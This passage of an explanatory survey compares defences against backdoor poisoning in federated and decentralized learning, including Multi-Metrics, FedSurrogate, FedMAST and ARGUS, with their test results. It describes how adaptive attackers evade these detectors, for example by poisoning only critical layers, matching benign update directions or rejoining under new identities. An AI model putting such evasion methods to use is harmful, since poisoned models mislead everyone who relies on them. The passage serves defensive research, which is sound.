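| FLAME | 0.56 | 37.24 | 0.56 | 5.12 |
| Multi-Metrics | 0.56 | 9.98 | 0.56 | 3.06 |

Only FLAME and Multi-Metrics coped with the last attack. The difference between their backdoor accuracies means little, because the percentages in that column fit a test set of 196 images, so 3.06% would be six images and 5.12% would be ten. The difference in main-task accuracy is more substantial. Multi-Metrics kept it at 86.86%, close to the 87.14% without a defence, while FLAME's noise helped reduce it to 81.41%.

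Multi-Metrics also worked on other kinds of data. On loan records, with each US state as a client, it reduced backdoor accuracy from 61.36% to 0%, and on tweets from 89.17% to 5.83%. On CINIC-10, a larger collection of photographs, it reduced backdoor accuracy from 36.22% to 4.59% but also lowered main-task accuracy by almost four percentage points. When half of all clients were malicious, it failed, as did every other defence in the comparison, because attackers then often made up a majority of the clients in a round.

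Huang and colleagues also ran the detector with some of its parts missing. These are the backdoor accuracies for the last two attacks in the table above:

| Distances used | Update kept close to the global model | Update kept close, with rare images as triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan | 25.56 | 64.80 |
| Euclidean | 17.78 | 54.08 |
| Cosine | 30.00 | 66.84 |
| Manhattan and Euclidean | 28.63 | 67.35 |
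| Manhattan and cosine | 23.68 | 6.63 |
| Euclidean and cosine | 16.11 | 63.78 |
| All three | 0.56 | 3.06 |
| All three, scaled by their maximum instead of whitened | 25.56 | 62.24 |

Most of the incomplete versions did worse than no defence. Scaling the three distances separately did not help either, so the gain comes from how whitening combines them. For example, the Euclidean distance never contributed most to the scores under either attack, yet removing it raised backdoor accuracy under the first attack from 0.56% to 23.68%. It was evidently useful as a reference for the other two distances.

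These are good results against attacks designed to evade other defences. Huang and colleagues assume that an attacker may know how the server combines the updates, but the four attacks in their main comparison all predate Multi-Metrics. For example, keeping an update close to the global model can get it past a limit on Euclidean distance.

### When does a backdoor survive?

*Hammer and Anvil* proposes a theory of which defences can stop which attacks. It describes a poisoned update by its deviation *δ*, the distance from the mean of the updates (not the Multi-Metrics score *δ*). The "anvil" is a defence such as Krum, FLAME or Multi-Metrics, which stops poisoned updates with a large deviation by rejecting them or limiting their influence. The "hammer" is a defence that removes a backdoor from the global model afterwards, for instance by training the model further on clean data. This works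 against updates with a small deviation, presumably because they leave a weaker backdoor.

Suppose that a filter stops every update whose deviation is above *δ*₁, and that further training erases every backdoor whose updates deviated by less than *δ*₂. A backdoor survives both defences only if

*δ*₂ < *δ* < *δ*₁

If *δ*₂ is 2 and *δ*₁ is 5, an attacker can succeed with a deviation of 4, but if *δ*₂ is 5 and *δ*₁ is 4, no deviation will work. A filter alone always leaves room for attacks below *δ*₁, and a removal method alone always leaves room for attacks above *δ*₂, so according to the theory, a server needs both, with no gap between the ranges they cover.

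The theory is useful for sorting defences, but it reduces an update to a single number. Two updates with the same deviation can point in different directions and may produce backdoors of different durability. A filter that measures angles, like FLAME's, has no single threshold *δ*₁ for every direction. The theory also does not predict the thresholds for a real network, so only experiments can show whether a particular pair closes the gap.

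### The full-information attacker

The experiments in *Hammer and Anvil* used 20 clients, of which one, two, four or eight were malicious. They covered CIFAR-10 with equal data, CIFAR-10 with unequal data (α = 0.5) and the MNIST handwritten digits. An attack counted as successful if backdoor accuracy exceeded 50%. The table shows the smallest number of malicious clients that defeated each defence. The last column is for CIFAR-10 with equal data when the server also trained the finished model on clean images.

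| Defence | CIFAR-10, equal data | CIFAR-10, unequal data | MNIST | CIFAR-10, equal data, with further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 1 | 1 | 1 | more than 8 |
| Limit on update length | 1 | – | – | 4 |
| Median of means | 2 | – | – | 2 |
| Median of means, repeated | 2 | – | – | 2 |
| FLAME | 2 | 4 | 8 | more than 8 |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | 2 | 4 | more than 8 |

Median of means divides the clients into random groups, averages each group and takes the median of those averages for every parameter. The repeated version does this ten times with different groups.

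Multi-Metrics was the hardest of the six defenses to defeat on CIFAR-10 with equal data, which supports the idea that several measures are better than one. But it still failed when a fifth of the clients were malicious. With unequal data, two malicious clients defeated it, which would make sense if poisoned models are harder to detect when benign models vary more. FLAME does not fit this explanation, because defeating it took more attackers with unequal data than with equal data.

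Krum did worst, selecting a single malicious client's update in every round on CIFAR-10 with equal data. Limiting the length of updates also failed against one attacker. With eight attackers, the backdoor succeeded at every limit tested. A stricter limit delayed the backdoor but reduced main-task accuracy by up to 20%.

### Combining a filter with further training

The removal method in *Hammer and Anvil* is clipped super-fine-tuning. The server trains the finished global model on clean data, repeatedly raising and lowering the learning rate to remove the backdoor. It also limits the size of each training step, because the model collapsed without this limit. Used alone with 2,000 clean images (4% of the training data), the method brought backdoor accuracy below 50% in only one of eight attacks.

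Combined with Krum, FLAME or Multi-Metrics, it withstood all the attacks, even with eight malicious clients. Combined with either version of median of means, it still failed against two attackers. Combining the two types of defence is therefore not enough in itself, and the theory did not predict which three pairs would work.

"Withstood" also depends on the 50% threshold. These are the results for the three successful pairs with eight malicious clients on CIFAR-10 with equal data, in per cent:

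| Filter, followed by further training | Backdoor accuracy | Main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 13.66 | 74.86 |
| Krum | 26.87 | 76.03 |
| Multi-Metrics | 35.51 | 79.56 |

With Multi-Metrics, the trigger still worked more than a third of the time. Ordinary errors can explain little of this, since the same combination left backdoor accuracies of only 3% to 4% after four older attacks that did not adapt to it. One success in three may be enough for an attacker who can try a trigger repeatedly. The pair with the best main-task accuracy also left the strongest backdoor.

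The paper argues that an attacker who already does as well as possible against the filter cannot do better against the combination. This would follow if only deviation mattered and the tested attacks were the best possible, but experiments cannot establish that. A separate test used an older attack designed to survive fine-tuning. With eight malicious clients and no filter, further training reduced its backdoor accuracy from 95.5% to 35.70%. The tests also used at most eight attackers out of twenty, while Krauß and Dmitrienko used nine.

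The server needs a reasonable amount of clean data for this repair. With 2,000 images, further training after Krum usually lowered main-task accuracy by one to four points. With 500 images, it lowered accuracy by 10 to 18 points. The smaller dataset often removed the backdoor more thoroughly, perhaps because the model overfitted and lost much of what it had learned, including the backdoor. After median of means, further training on 500 images reduced main-task accuracy from 84.53% to 32.97% in one case. Using more than 2,000 images, which is fewer than the roughly 2,400 each client held, brought little further benefit.

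### What this implies for MESAS

*Hammer and Anvil* did not test MESAS because its code was not public. The paper says MESAS works similarly to Multi-Metrics and predicts that the full-information attacker could defeat MESAS in a similar way if the paper's theory of backdoors is correct. Krauß and Dmitrienko, however, call MESAS the first defence robust against strong adaptive attackers.

The two statements are compatible because they concern different attackers. The attacker in the MESAS experiments knew the defence but did not use the other clients' updates. Krauß and Dmitrienko also acknowledge that researchers may find better ways to match several measures at once.

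A method that defeats Multi-Metrics might not defeat MESAS. Multi-Metrics computes three numbers for the whole model, whereas MESAS computes six for every layer, including COUNT, which ordinary training cannot easily adjust. But MESAS is more lenient in another respect, because it removes nothing unless a test raises an alarm, so a poisoned model only has to avoid standing out. Multi-Metrics always removes a fixed share of the models, so a poisoned model has to score better than some of the benign ones. It is hard to say which difference matters more without running the experiment.

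### Many models, few numbers

There is also a general reason to doubt that any fixed set of measures is enough. For a network with 20 layers, MESAS uses 126 numbers per model, six for each layer and six for the whole model. Dividing the network into more layers might give a few hundred. That is still far fewer than ResNet-18's eleven million parameters, so a huge number of different models must have the same values on every measure, just as many models have the same value on a single distance.

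A model with three parameters is enough to show this. Let the global model be (0, 0, 5), and compare three updates:

| | (0.3, 0.4, 0) | (0.4, −0.3, 0) | (0.4, 0.3, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan distance | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Euclidean distance | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cosine distance, local model to global model | about 0.005 | about 0.005 | about 0.005 |
| COUNT | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Multi-Metrics cannot distinguish between any of the three updates, although the first two are at right angles to each other. COUNT distinguishes the second from the others. The first and third have the same values for all six MESAS measures because they contain the same changes in a different order.

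In a real layer, there are vastly more ways to rearrange the same changes, but almost all of them would ruin the network. A useful poisoned model has to classify ordinary images correctly, respond to the trigger and keep doing so after the server averages it with benign models. The argument from numbers shows that there is room to hide, and leaves open whether an effective backdoor fits into that room. (Formal results on undetectable backdoors do construct examples, but in a different setting.)

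The adversarial dilemma protects the server completely only if every model with a backdoor strong enough to survive averaging has at least one measure outside the benign range. Nobody has proved this for MESAS or Multi-Metrics. In practice, it would also be enough if exceptions existed but attackers could not find them. The attackers in the MESAS experiments could not match COUNT, which supports only this weaker condition. In a few of these experiments, Krauß and Dmitrienko matched VAR, but main-task accuracy then fell sharply.

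Whether either condition holds also depends on the number of attackers. If several clients work on the same backdoor, each can contribute less and stay closer to normal. This probably explains why two attackers failed against Multi-Metrics on CIFAR-10 with equal data and four succeeded. The size of the network may matter too. *Hammer and Anvil* suggests that FLAME was harder to defeat on MNIST partly because the network there had fewer parameters in which to hide a backdoor. However, four attackers defeated Multi-Metrics on both datasets.

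### How much can an attacker know?

An attacker who controls a few clients does not normally see the updates that other clients send. To get them, the attacker would need access to the server or to unprotected traffic, or a system where clients receive one another's models. The attacker would also need the updates before its own deadline. Both conditions are hard to meet in an ordinary round, where clients upload at about the same time over encrypted connections.

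Testing against a full-information attacker is still sensible, because a defence that withstands one should also withstand the same attack by someone who knows less. But although an attacker with exact knowledge of the benign updates defeated Multi-Metrics, one who had to guess them might have failed.

Guessing may be fairly easy, though, because an attacker facing a detector that uses summary numbers needs to know only the normal range of each number, which is much less information than the updates themselves. Krauß and Dmitrienko assume that attackers can estimate these values by training benign models on their own clean data. In their main experiment, the attackers' images came from the same pool as everyone else's, so the estimates were probably good. If hospitals or phones hold very different data, the attackers' own models may be a poor guide to the others. But unequal data also widen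 the normal range, so an inaccurate estimate is less likely to expose the attack.

Two later attacks suggest that exact knowledge of the benign updates is often unnecessary. AutoAdapt, the automated attacker in *Automatic Adversarial Adaption for Stealthy Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, met 26 of 28 constraints on the cosine and Euclidean distances of individual layers, and very nearly met the other two, while its backdoor remained effective. Neves (2025) reports in *Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning* that the MIGO attack evaded ten defences and reached backdoor accuracies above 90%, although the attacker had no detailed knowledge of the other clients' data.

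## FedSurrogate and FedMAST: combining distance with other evidence

Most of the detectors described so far assess a model using a few distances within a single round. Two detectors from May and September 2026 also use other evidence. FedSurrogate focuses on the layers where clients disagree most and keeps a score for each client from round to round. FedMAST measures how a change is distributed inside the network and whether that pattern drifts over time. Both ideas have precedents, since MESAS measures every layer and FoolsGold adds up a client's past updates.

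### FLDetector: predicting a client's next update

An honest client trains on the same data every time, so its updates should change predictably as the global model changes. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *FLDetector*, turned this into a test. Each client sends its gradient *g*, and the server predicts the next one from the last:

predicted *g* = previous *g* + *H* × (change in *G*)

*H* describes how fast gradients change as the parameters change. The server estimates it from recent rounds and uses the same *H* for every client.

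Suppose a model has one parameter, which has just fallen by 0.1, and *H* is 4. The server predicts that the value each client sends will change by 4 × −0.1 = −0.4. An honest client that last sent 2.0 now sends 1.6, as predicted. A malicious client that reverses its gradients last sent −2.0 and now sends −1.6. The server predicted −2.4, so the gap is 0.8. The server averages each client's gaps over ten rounds. If the averages form more than one cluster, it removes the clients with the larger averages and restarts training.

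In tests on CIFAR-10, 28 of 100 clients were malicious and the server took the median of each parameter. Backdoor accuracy for three attacks was 91% to 95% without FLDetector and at most 2.4% with it. But missing a few malicious clients could undo the benefit if the server used plain averaging. In one such case on MNIST, FLDetector missed about three of the 28 attackers, and backdoor accuracy stayed at 99.6%.

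Zhang and colleagues also tested attackers who trained their updates to match the server's prediction. More of them escaped detection, but their backdoors became too weak to be effective. In *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) later defeated FLDetector with updates that stayed consistent across rounds, raising the global model's error rate to 90% or more on all five datasets. Their attack aimed to ruin the model, however, not to plant a backdoor.

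FLDetector looks for inconsistent behavior, whereas FedSurrogate and FedMAST look for clients that remain unusual round after round. A consistent attacker therefore gives FedSurrogate and FedMAST more evidence.

### Do a few layers carry the backdoor?

In *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers*, Zhuang, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a clean five-layer network and a backdoored copy, then swapped layers between them. Only one layer determined whether the backdoor worked. Replacing it in the backdoored network with the clean version disabled the backdoor, and copying the backdoored version into the clean network installed it. Larger networks such as ResNet-18 also had a small set of critical layers. *Exploiting Layer-Specific Vulnerabilities to Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning* (2026) also starts from the premise that backdoors depend on a small set of layers.

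This helps attackers as well as defenders. When Zhuang and colleagues confined the backdoor to the critical layers of a ResNet-18, FLAME accepted 93% of the poisoned models on unequal CIFAR-10 data, compared with under 6% for an ordinary attack. FLAME measures distance over the whole model, which diluted the change.

A detector could avoid the dilution by checking only the critical layers, but it has to know which layers those are. Yaldiz, Zhang and Avestimehr, in *Secure Federated Learning against Model Poisoning Attacks via Client Filtering*, proposed a detector that checks only the last layer. Attackers evaded FoolsGold because it had the same restriction. FedSurrogate makes a new choice of layers to check in every round.

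### How FedSurrogate works

The server cannot swap layers and measure backdoor accuracy, because it does not know the trigger. FedSurrogate uses disagreement among the clients as a substitute:

1. For each layer, the server averages the cosine distance between every two clients' updates. It selects the five layers with the highest averages.
2. It clusters the clients by their updates in those layers, using HDBSCAN as FLAME does. It provisionally trusts the majority cluster and suspects everyone else.
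3. It gives each client a score based on a fixed set of middle and late layers, and averages this with the client's scores from earlier rounds. It moves trusted clients with unusually high averages to the suspects, and rescues suspects with low ones.
4. For each remaining suspect, it finds the most similar trusted client and copies that client's five selected layers into the suspect's model.
5. It averages all the models. Trusted clients have a weight of 1, rescued clients 0.7 and repaired models 0.3.

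The first step detects disagreement between updates, whatever its cause. Suppose four of twenty clients are malicious, and the cosine distance in some layer is 1.0 between a benign and a poisoned update and 0.4 between any other two. Then 64 of the 190 pairs are mixed, and the layer's average distance is 0.60. A layer in which benign clients differ by 0.60 because of their data would rank just as high. With a single attacker, only 19 pairs are mixed and the average falls to 0.46, so a lone attacker hardly affects which layers the server selects.

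The score in the third step is harder to interpret. If *Uᵢ* is a client's update in the fixed layers and *Ū* is the average update, the score is the cosine of the angle between *Uᵢ* − *Ū* and *Ū*, rescaled to range from 0 to 1 within the round. *FedSurrogate* describes high scores as typical of benign clients, but its algorithm demotes clients with high scores and rescues those with low ones.

A small example may explain why the algorithm works anyway. Suppose sixteen benign clients submit (1, 0) and four malicious clients submit (0, 1). The average is (0.8, 0.2), and the benign clients have the higher score. If the malicious clients submit (0, 3) instead, the average becomes (0.8, 0.6), and they have the higher score. The order reverses once the poisoned updates are more than twice as long as the benign ones. In the experiments, malicious clients trained for five passes over their data and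 benign clients for two, so the poisoned updates may well have been long enough. If so, the rule depends on how long attackers train, because the score reflects the size of an update as well as its direction.

If the server wrongly suspects an honest client, repairing the client's model keeps some of what it learned. If the client is an attacker, its unrepaired layers still enter the average, but with little weight. With sixteen trusted models and four repaired ones from attackers, the attackers supply 1.2 / 17.2, or 7%, of the average in those layers, instead of 20%. This is safe only if the server repaired the layers that carry the backdoor.

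### What FedSurrogate's tests found

The main experiments used 20 clients, including four malicious ones, and all 20 took part in each of the 100 rounds. The data were split unevenly among clients (α = 0.5), and the poisoned-data rate was 0.3. A small four-layer network classified MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST clothing, and a ResNet-18 classified photographs from CIFAR-10 and the 100-class CIFAR-100. The table covers full-trigger, split-trigger and Neurotoxin attacks. It gives accuracies as averages over the three attacks and error rates as ranges, all in percentages.

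| Dataset | Main-task accuracy: no defence | Main-task accuracy: FedSurrogate | Backdoor accuracy: no defence | Backdoor accuracy: FedSurrogate | Missed poisoned models | Rejected benign models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.16 | 99.10 | 99.69 | 0.09 | 0–0.5 | 1.1–1.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90.05 | 88.78 | 97.10 | 0.16 | 0–0.2 | 1.1–1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.05 | 87.65 | 81.91 | 1.77 | 0.2–1.0 | 5.2–9.1 |
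| CIFAR-100 | 69.75 | 66.68 | 76.62 | 0.24 | 0.2–1.2 | 2.3–7.9 |

FLAME kept backdoor accuracy about as low as FedSurrogate did on both CIFAR datasets, so FedSurrogate's advantage there is that it rejects fewer honest clients. FLAME rejected about 32% of benign models, or roughly five of the sixteen, which would fit with it usually accepting only eleven models, a bare majority. FLAME's main-task accuracy was 83.30% on CIFAR-10 and 56.75% on CIFAR-100.

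*FedSurrogate* claims the lowest rate of rejected benign models in every setting, but its results include exceptions. Against Neurotoxin on CIFAR-100, FoolsGold rejected 1.0% of benign models, compared with 7.9% for FedSurrogate, and also missed fewer poisoned models. When clients held equal data, FoolsGold nearly matched FedSurrogate on CIFAR-10, with a main-task accuracy of 91.02% against 91.22% and a backdoor accuracy of 0.46% against 0.37%. FedSurrogate's extra steps seem worthwhile mainly when data are unequal.

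The attackers' share matters more. On CIFAR-10 with the full trigger, backdoor accuracy stayed below 1.6% with up to seven attackers among twenty clients. It rose to 15.32% with eight and 74.94% with nine, the number in the main MESAS and CrowdGuard experiments. With nine attackers, FedSurrogate has the same difficulty as FLAME, because the benign clients can form a majority cluster only if none of them is unusual enough to be left out.

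Three further tests on CIFAR-10 used attackers who knew more. The first attacker knew which layers carry the backdoor. The other two knew the whole defence and trained benign models on their own clean data to learn what a normal update looks like. All figures are percentages.

| Attacker | Main-task accuracy | Backdoor accuracy | Missed poisoned models | Rejected benign models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
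| Poisoned only the critical layers | 84.69 | 1.08 | 4.5 | 16.4 |
| Matched benign directions in every layer | 87.54 | 1.28 | 0.2 | 9.9 |
| Matched directions and poisoned only some layers | 87.59 | 2.54 | 0.2 | 3.1 |

On CIFAR-100, backdoor accuracy was below 0.3% in all three cases. The first attacker caused the most trouble on CIFAR-10, mostly by making FedSurrogate reject more honest clients.

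### The traces that FedMAST measures

Subramanian, Khan and Islam (2026), in *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces*, start from the idea that an attacker who hides one sign of a backdoor will often strengthen another. For example, keeping the whole update short may force the attacker to concentrate the change in the last few layers. FedMAST therefore computes 22 features of each update, which describe its size, its direction, how the change is divided among layers, its internal shape, and how well individual layers agree with those of other clients.

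Some of the shape features use singular values. The server can arrange a layer's update as a table of numbers, and the table's singular values show how strongly the layer changed along each of several independent patterns. Suppose one update has singular values 5 and 0 and another has 4 and 3. Both have a Euclidean length of 5, but the largest value's share of the total is 1 for the first update, which consists of a single pattern, and 4/7, or about 0.57, for the second, which mixes two. This share can therefore reveal an unusual update even when its length is normal.

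The server converts each feature into a standardized value *z*, which shows how far a client lies from the round's median in units of the typical spread. It then computes three main scores:

- The round score takes the two most extreme values in each of the five groups of features, averages them, and keeps the largest average.
- The pair score combines two features that Subramanian and colleagues expect to be linked, such as the size of the change in a late layer and the update's distance from past updates. For values *z*₁ and *z*₂ it is √(*z*₁² + *z*₂²), and the server keeps the largest of four pairs.
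- The history score compares a client's features with those of updates that the server accepted earlier.

The pair score does not test whether two features fit together, although Subramanian and colleagues present it that way. Values of 2 and 2 give the same score as 2 and −2, even if the two features normally rise together. The whitening step in Multi-Metrics would distinguish the two cases. The pair score is still useful because it can flag a client that is moderately unusual in both features. In one test, removing it raised the share of missed poisoned models from 1% to 8%, though backdoor accuracy rose only from 1.50% to 1.82%.

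A fourth score, spectral drift, follows each client over time. It rises when the changes in the client's middle and late layers are spread over more patterns than other clients' changes. Each time the client takes part, the server computes

new drift = 0.7 × old drift + 0.3 × this round's value

Averaging makes a weak but persistent signal easier to detect. If the values vary independently from round to round, the average eventually varies 0.42 times as much as the individual values, so a constant shift becomes about 2.4 times as large relative to the variation. Because the score keeps its sign, values in opposite directions cancel out, and only drift in one direction can count as suspicious.

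### How FedMAST contains suspect updates

The server normally rejects a client if at least two of the three main scores exceed their thresholds, or if spectral drift alone does. It then checks whether the accepted group as a whole is less similar to past updates than the rejected group is, which could mean it has accepted the attackers. If so, it selects the clients again by their closeness to past updates.

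If nothing is suspicious, the server averages the accepted updates. Otherwise it takes the median of each parameter, which reduces the influence of any attacker it missed, and leaves the round out of its record of normal behaviour. If fewer than three updates remain, it keeps the old global model.

Depending on the attack, the server fell back on the median in 56% to 100% of the rounds in which attackers were active. FedMAST's low backdoor accuracies therefore reflect both detection and containment.

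### What FedMAST's tests found

The main experiments used CIFAR-10, 100 clients with mildly unequal data (α = 0.9) and a small version of ResNet-18 with about 270,000 parameters. The server drew ten clients in each of 200 rounds, and one to four of the ten were malicious. It started with a record of 50 attack-free rounds. All rates and accuracies in the table are percentages, and the last row is for an attacker adapted to FedMAST.

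| Attack | Attackers among ten clients | Backdoor accuracy: best rival tested | Backdoor accuracy: FedMAST | Main-task accuracy: FedMAST | Missed poisoned models | Rejected benign models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned model kept close to benign ones | 1 | 85.72 | 2.63 | 94.58 | 3.50 | 16.28 |
| Neurotoxin | 1 | 94.37 | 1.10 | 94.52 | 0 | 10.44 |
| Only critical layers poisoned | 1 | 99.97 | 1.01 | 94.46 | 0 | 15.44 |
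| Each layer aligned with benign directions | 3 | 94.69 | 1.61 | 95.76 | 7.73 | 23.75 |
| Trigger split among attackers | 4 | 89.52 | 0.93 | 94.36 | 0 | 4.23 |
| Attackers in coordinated roles | 3 | 85.34 | 1.17 | 94.01 | 0 | 9.82 |
| Adapted to FedMAST | 1 | 26.23 | 0.95 | 94.77 | 0 | 14.65 |

The rivals differed from attack to attack. FLAME was the best rival in the last four rows, and the first three rows each had only one. Subramanian and colleagues did not test FedSurrogate, and its main-task accuracies are not comparable with FedMAST's. FedMAST's network has about a fortieth as many parameters as FedSurrogate's and still scored higher on the same dataset, probably because training began from a model that was already good.

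FedMAST also kept backdoor accuracy below 0.3% on two sets of handwritten characters, EMNIST-Balanced and FEMNIST. It added 2.7 seconds per round.

FedMAST's main drawback is that it rejects honest clients, some much more often than others. Across the six standard attacks, five clients accounted for 6.5% of benign appearances but 33.2% of benign rejections, and the server rejected them 69.2% of the time. In the layer-aligned attack, which the researchers examined more closely, the clients that FedMAST rejected most often had fairly ordinary mixtures of labels. The drift threshold may be partly responsible. It is the 85th percentile of all clients with enough history, subject to a fixed minimum, so about 15% of those clients can lie above it even when nobody is attacking.

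The defence weakened gradually as the number of attackers increased. In the layer-aligned attack with five attackers among ten participants, backdoor accuracy averaged 8.15% and had reached 14.32% by the last round.

### Did the attackers adapt to the new evidence?

FedSurrogate's two defence-aware attackers knew about the score memory but adapted only to the cosine distances within layers. *FedSurrogate* attributes much of its success in catching them to the memory. That is plausible, but running the same attacks with the memory switched off would test it better. Nobody tried to keep the accumulated score normal, or to plant a backdoor that survives the replacement of the selected layers.

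FedMAST's adapted attacker went further and tried to disguise the size, direction and layer distribution of its updates, but this had little effect on the scores. The round and history scores each flagged 100% of the attacker's updates and the pair score flagged 99.8%, almost exactly as for the unadapted attack. Spectral drift flagged 51.5%, up from 28%. Either these traces are very hard to remove or the attempt was weak, and one attack is not enough to tell which. Unlike the full-information attacker in *Hammer and Anvil*, this attacker did not know the benign updates, the thresholds or the stored history.

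The older layer-aligned attack was a harder test, although its designers were not targeting FedMAST. Each of the three main scores flagged less than 2% of its updates, while spectral drift flagged 89%. Without spectral drift, FedMAST missed about 70% of the poisoned models and backdoor accuracy rose to 24.14%. The three main scores draw on the same 22 features, so they tend to fail together, and in this case the defence depended on a single measure. Subramanian and colleagues leave attacks that target that measure to future work.

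### What a history requires

*FLARE* (2025) points out that detectors judging each round separately can miss an attacker who behaves well at first. But a good record can protect a client that later turns malicious, depending on how the server averages scores across rounds. FedSurrogate gives all past rounds equal weight. If a client's score was 0.1 for 50 rounds and then rises to 0.9, its average takes more than 30 further rounds to pass 0.4, the highest score at which FedSurrogate rescues a suspect. With FedMAST's formula, the average would pass 0.4 in two rounds.

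Detection also depends on an attacker taking part often enough to build up a record. FedMAST ignores spectral drift until a client has appeared five times. If the server draws ten of 100 clients at random, that takes 50 rounds on average, and an attacker who appears only once or twice leaves no usable history. Attackers probably took part more often than this in the experiments. FedMAST missed every attacker in five of the layer-aligned attack's 181 rounds (2.76%), as one would expect if the same attackers returned every round. In FedSurrogate's tests, all clients took part in every round.

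FedMAST can start without an attack-free record, at least against some attacks. When a malicious client was active from the first round, FedMAST accepted that client's updates in the first two rounds, and backdoor accuracy reached about 20%. It rejected all 98 later poisoned updates.

A history is of little use if an attacker can return under a new name. Szeląg, Chin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Integrating Identity-Based Identification against Adaptive Adversaries in Federated Learning*, using 20 clients and an attack meant to reduce accuracy. When expelled clients could reconnect and change their attack, a model predicting diabetes ended with 50.5% accuracy under Krum. It ended with 74% when cryptographic identification kept expelled clients out. Identification works only where new identities are hard to obtain, which is more realistic for hospitals than for anonymous phone users.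 Subramanian and colleagues did not test attackers who change identity.

Storage need not be a problem. FLDetector keeps the last ten changes in the global model and in the combined update, which take about 0.9 gigabytes for a network with eleven million parameters. Its formula also requires each client's previous update, which adds 4.4 gigabytes for 100 clients. FedSurrogate needs only an average score and a count for each client. FedMAST needs a modest set of numbers per client, plus shared reference data.

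The loss of privacy is harder to avoid. Both detectors need to see each client's updates and link them over many rounds, even if the client uses a pseudonym. Checking whether several pseudonyms belong to one attacker can require still more data, such as the IP addresses, network behaviour and social connections that *FedRecover* (2022) lists. *FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) offers a compromise in which the server sees only the combined updates of overlapping groups and infers which clients are malicious. Larger groups reveal less about each client but make an attacker harder to identify.

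## Detection among peers without a central server

All the detectors described so far need a server that receives every model in a round, even when clients do some of the checking, as in CrowdGuard. Decentralized learning has no server. Each participant, or node, exchanges models only with a few neighbours, so no node receives every model. In each round, a node trains its model on its own data, sends the result to its neighbours and averages the models it receives with its own. Changes to one node's model can therefore reach distant nodes over several rounds.

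Backdoors spread in the same way. In *Your Neighbors Know*, Biswas, Boutet and colleagues (2026) placed one attacker in a network of 16 nodes, each with three neighbours, that trained on CIFAR-10. Backdoor accuracy reached about 60% on average across the honest nodes and more than 80% among the attacker's neighbours. When the attacker stopped after 100 rounds, the average fell by only 30 percentage points over the next 80 rounds.

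### Too few models to compare

A node with six neighbours can compare seven models, including its own. The tests in MESAS have little power with ten models and even less with seven. For example, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares three values with three others, so its exact p-value cannot fall below 0.1.

Detection is harder in smaller neighbourhoods. When Biswas and colleagues ran Multi-Krum at nodes with three neighbours, each update's score was its squared distance to just one other update. In a ring, each node has two neighbours and so receives only two updates. The distance between them is the same whichever one it is measured from, so it cannot be used to identify the outlier.

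Attackers who are rare in the network can still supply most of the models that one node compares. Suppose there are 100 nodes with six neighbours each, and each node compares its own model with its neighbours' models. Four attackers make up 4% of the network, but if all four are neighbours of the same node, they supply four of the seven models it compares. A detector that trusts the majority will then tend to reject the honest models. With 15 attackers placed at random, an honest node has about a 0.4% chance of having at least four malicious neighbours. With 30, the chance is 6.7%, so about five of the 70 honest nodes would have a malicious majority.

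*Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* (Gabrielli and Tolomei, 2026) shows that the harm done by a given number of attackers can vary greatly with their positions in the network. Since attackers may be able to choose those positions, tests that place them arbitrarily may overstate how well a defence works.

*Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2024), which studies decentralized averaging, also measures attackers by their weight in each honest node's neighbourhood rather than by their total number. Above a threshold that depends on how well the honest nodes are connected, no method can guarantee that the honest nodes will move closer to their average. If every node is connected to every other, the threshold is one third of the nodes. Like the one-half limit for a central server, this threshold applies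 to averaging and does not directly limit backdoor detection.

A node also lacks a shared global model to use as a reference, so it has to use its own model, which may already contain the backdoor. Bouchiha, Blanc and Han (2026), in *BackDFL*, identify this and the small number of visible neighbours as the two reasons why detectors designed for a server work less well among peers. They tested 13 defences in a network of 20 nodes, three of them malicious, where each node had ten neighbours. The table gives the backdoor accuracy, in per cent, at the worst-affected honest node under A3FL, an attack that optimises its trigger during training.

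| Detector | CIFAR-10, equal data | CIFAR-10, unequal data | Traffic signs, equal data | Traffic signs, unequal data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 37.0 | 77.6 | 4.9 | 85.1 |
| FLAME | 40.0 | 43.6 | 4.7 | 36.4 |
| Multi-Metrics | 18.4 | 62.5 | 6.7 | 80.1 |

Across all the attacks tested, unequal data hurt Multi-Krum and Multi-Metrics more than any other defence. FLAME was less affected, perhaps because its clipping and noise weaken whatever its filter misses. But a stronger attack, IBA, reached at least 67% on CIFAR-10 against all 13 defences, even with equal data.

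### Comparing recovered triggers

Biswas and colleagues designed a detector, ARGUS, that avoids comparing different models with one another. An attacker normally sends the same model to all its neighbours, so they can examine it separately and compare what they find:

1. For each possible label, a node searches for a small change to its own images that makes the received model give that label. The result is a candidate trigger.
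2. If the best candidate works on more than half of the node's test images, the node flags the model and asks the sender's other neighbours what they found.
3. Each of them sends back its own candidate trigger or replies that the model is not suspicious.
4. The node rejects the model if enough of the other candidates resemble its own. In most of the experiments, one was enough.
5. After two rejections in a row, the node treats the sender as a suspect and ignores its models. If it rejects another within the next three rounds, it excludes the sender permanently.

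A node needs a second opinion because a model trained mostly on cats may label almost any image a cat after a small change to the image, which the node could easily mistake for a backdoor. In that case, the candidate trigger depends heavily on the node's own images, so two nodes will usually find different patterns. If there is a real backdoor, both should find something close to the attacker's trigger.

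ARGUS measures the resemblance with structural similarity, a standard image-comparison score that equals 1 for identical images. To set the threshold, Biswas and colleagues generated 10,000 pairs of smooth random patterns and chose the value that only 1% of pairs exceeded, which was 0.42 for CIFAR-10. The calculation requires the image size and some details of the network, but not the trigger or any training data.

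On highly unequal CIFAR-10 data, nodes that relied only on their own search rejected 82% of all updates. With confirmation from neighbours, they rejected 14%, close to the attackers' 12.5% share of the network.

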